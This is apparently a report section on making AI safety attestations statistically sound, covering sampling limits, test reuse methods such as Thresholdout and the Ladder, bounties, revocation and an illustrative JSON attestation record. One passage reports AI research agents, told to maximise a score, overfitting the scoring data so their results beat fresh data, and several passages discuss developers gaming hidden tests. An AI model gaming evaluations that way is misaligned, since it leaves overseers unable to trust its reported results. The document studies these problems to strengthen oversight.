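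Sampling is bad at detecting rare dangers within a single model. Kaur calculates that if a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts, there is an 81% chance that 2,100 prompts would produce none. Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence. If a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attempt cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur estimates that matching this would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful answers, if unsafe models give one once in 1,000 prompts and safe models half as often. But when an expert tries a hundred approaches and adapts each to the last answer, they count together as one trial.

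### When the limit lapses

A limit measured on P doesn't apply to other systems or other uses. Kaur points out that a fault could affect almost no test cases but almost all real ones, so a clean test puts no limit on failures in real use unless something links the two. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is evidence that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary users, but it doesn't show how well they represent attackers. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between test and real tasks, but only if the difference is known.

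Developers can also move their systems outside P. A developer that learns the evaluator misses some kind of fault can submit systems with that fault, which may have been very rare among the 300. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) showed how strong this effect can be in machine learning in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They gave AI research agents access to the data that would be used to score their models and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the models scored more than 10% better on that data than on fresh data. The tasks had nothing to do with safety, but a developer that needs a "pass" has a similar incentive.

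### Reusing a hidden test

Writing a new test for every submission would prevent developers from adapting to the test, but good tests are expensive. Statisticians have found ways to reuse a hidden test while limiting what each reported result reveals about it.

Dwork and colleagues call theirs Thresholdout. The developer has a practice set and the testing body keeps a hidden set from the same source, as with AILuminate's prompts. For each submission, the testing body does the following:

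1. It compares the system's average score on the practice set with its average on the hidden set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point with some random noise added, it returns the practice score, which the developer already knew.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

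The noise hides the influence of any single test item, so the developer can't tune a system to individual items. The number of questions the testing body can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided the developer's practice scores are rarely misleading.

The guarantee is less useful for a small number of submissions. The published theorem requires about 25 million test items to answer 50 questions to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, given a budget of five. Fifty fresh sets of about 1,520 items each would give the same accuracy with 76,000 items in total. The theorem's constants are worst-case figures, and the method may work with far fewer items in practice, but a laboratory couldn't cite the theorem as proof that it does.

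*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler method for competitions. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a fixed step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise, the participant sees the old score again. With a step of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a score can improve only about 20 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the test items. For k submissions and n test items, the error in the published score grows at most in proportion to the cube root of log(kn)/n. On an ordinary leaderboard, it can grow with the square root of k.

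Bertran and colleagues reduce the feedback to one bit, "better" or "not better". With 5,000 test items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, they prove that every best score is within 4.7 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. The proof counts the possible feedback histories, which number only about 14 million by the seventh improvement. Their agents did at least as well with this one bit as with full scores.

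An error of 4.7 points would be too large to distinguish a harmful share of 0.5% from one of 2%. But Bertran and colleagues also use a formula that gives a much tighter bound when the measured share is near zero. If the measured share were 0.5%, it would put the true share below about 1.5%.

Reporting more detailed results weakens this protection. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards with several criteria, where many submissions can be the best on some combination of them. The test needs to grow only with log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but it must grow with the square root of k once the number of criteria is proportional to log k.

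Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. The 90th-percentile gap between scores on the reused test and on fresh data averaged 8.4 points when feedback was given separately for each task, and 4.1 points when it was a single overall score. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a laboratory is likely to allow. They also leave open how often ordinary developers run into the problem. Still, a laboratory that reported a separate score for each of AILuminate's 12 hazard categories after every attempt would reveal more than it needs to.

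Limits on resubmission also have to apply to developers rather than accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder handles many submissions well, but the size of the test it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The laboratory should therefore count k for each developer together with its subsidiaries and partners, and publish the count. In simulations, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that privately testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points on Chatbot Arena's scale, and readers of the published score could not correct for this.

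For a pass-or-fail attestation, a strict cap on submissions may be enough. If the evaluator reveals only verdicts and each submission has a 1% chance of falsely passing, five submissions give at most a 5% chance of a false pass.

### Secrecy, bounties and second opinions

The SHA-3 candidates were public, but an evaluator's prompts lose their value once developers can train on them. A laboratory can compromise by putting the digest of its hidden prompts in every attestation and publishing the prompts when it retires them. Anyone can then confirm that these are the prompts it used, because collision resistance prevents it from substituting a better set. But outsiders can't examine the prompts until they are retired, so if they find a serious fault in a test that was used for a year, every attestation from that year is in doubt. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep hidden prompts under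 controlled access, which allows earlier criticism but adds another party that could leak them.

A laboratory could also offer a bounty for finding false passes, which would give outside researchers more reason to look. However, a panel would have to confirm that each winning system is unsafe, and researchers would have an incentive to build contrived systems far outside P. A single success would disprove the claim that the evaluator never errs, but it wouldn't disprove a β of 1%, because the researcher went looking for an exception. An unclaimed bounty is reassuring only if the organisers know how many people tried and how hard, as with JH. Every attempt also reveals something about the test, so the laboratory should run the bounty on a separate set of prompts.

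If two evaluators each had a β of 1% and their errors were independent, only 0.01% of unsafe systems would pass both, but language models often share mistakes. Showing directly that the joint rate is below 0.01% would require testing about 30,000 unsafe systems. Requiring a second pass also rejects more safe systems. The rule must require both passes, because a developer who can choose which result to publish gets a second chance to pass.

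Each evaluator might do better with deeper access to the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes several levels of access, from seeing only a model's inputs and outputs to having full access to its weights. At an intermediate level, outside evaluators can run any analysis on the model but can't copy it. Tlaie and Farrell argue that examining a model's internal activity can reveal dangerous abilities that don't show up in its answers. They point out that EU law already gives auditors of very large online platforms access to source code.

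Remote access also creates opportunities to steal or tamper with a model. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluations on the developer's premises, but consider them currently infeasible. Whether the extra risk is worth taking depends on how much the access lowers β. The laboratory could measure that reduction by testing its internal methods on the same 300 unsafe systems.

### Expiry and revocation

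An attestation should expire because the systems in P change and developers gradually learn about the test. A short lifetime limits the harm from an outdated verdict. But each renewal costs money, and it also reveals another result, so it must count towards k.

Some problems need a response before an attestation expires. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that a certificate nobody can withdraw doesn't limit a system's later behaviour, while monitoring with the power to revoke can, although the system then completes fewer tasks. The laboratory could publish a signed list of the safety attestations it has withdrawn. This protects only relying parties who check the list, so an expiry date is still useful for those who don't.

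### An attestation that states its assumption

Published proposals already cover some of the necessary fields. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a machine-readable safety claim with six fields: the property, a description, the metric, its value, the evidence and the context. None is dedicated to an error bound, a submission count or an expiry date, though the context field could hold all three. Zhao's software updates the claims as developers change and combine components, and can block a release that no longer meets the safety policy. These updates account for changes to the system, but not for a test that has become outdated.

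Kaur's reporting template has fields for the number of trials and failures, the correlation between trials, an upper limit and the detection rate on a positive control, but none for earlier submissions or expiry. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. The template is a proposal, and in July 2026 Kaur still described an "absence of field-level standards" of this kind.

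Suppose Heron-2 passed on its second submission. The laboratory could add these made-up fields to the predicate of its signed record:

```json
{
  "assumption": "P(false pass within k submissions) <= errorBound",
  "unsafeMeans": "at least 2% of answers harmful",
  "population": "English text chat models without tools, 2026",
  "submissions": {"allowed": 5, "used": 2, "feedback": "verdict only"},
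  "validation": {"unsafeSystems": 300, "falsePasses": 0},
  "confidence": 0.95,
  "errorBound": 0.05,
  "expires": "2027-02-16T00:00:00Z",
  "revocationList": "lab-revocations"
}
```

The error bound is 5 × 1% = 5%. It is based on the five submissions allowed, rather than the two used, because the developer could have continued after a second failure.

A relying party first checks the signature, the model's digest, the expiry date and the revocation list. It then has to decide whether its use falls within the population. If it plans to connect Heron-2 to a web search tool, the signature is still valid but the 5% no longer applies. The same is true if it has reason to think the developer trained Heron-2 to pass this test.

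If the assumption applies, the relying party can combine it with its own estimate of how many submitted models are unsafe. Suppose it thinks 10% are unsafe and all the safe ones pass. The odds that a model with a pass is unsafe are then at most 0.1 × 0.05 to 0.9, or 1 to 180. By Kaur's rule, if using an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the relying party should go ahead only if the odds are no worse than 1 to 100. Here they are better, so it can use Heron-2, unless the chance of a wrong system or a dishonest signer changes the result.

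If it thinks that half of the submitted models are unsafe, the limit on the odds is only 1 to 20, and it should ask for stronger evidence. Allowing only one submission would lower the error bound to 1% and the limit on the odds to 1 to 100. To get the same limit with five submissions, the laboratory would have to test its evaluator on about 1,500 unsafe systems without a false pass.
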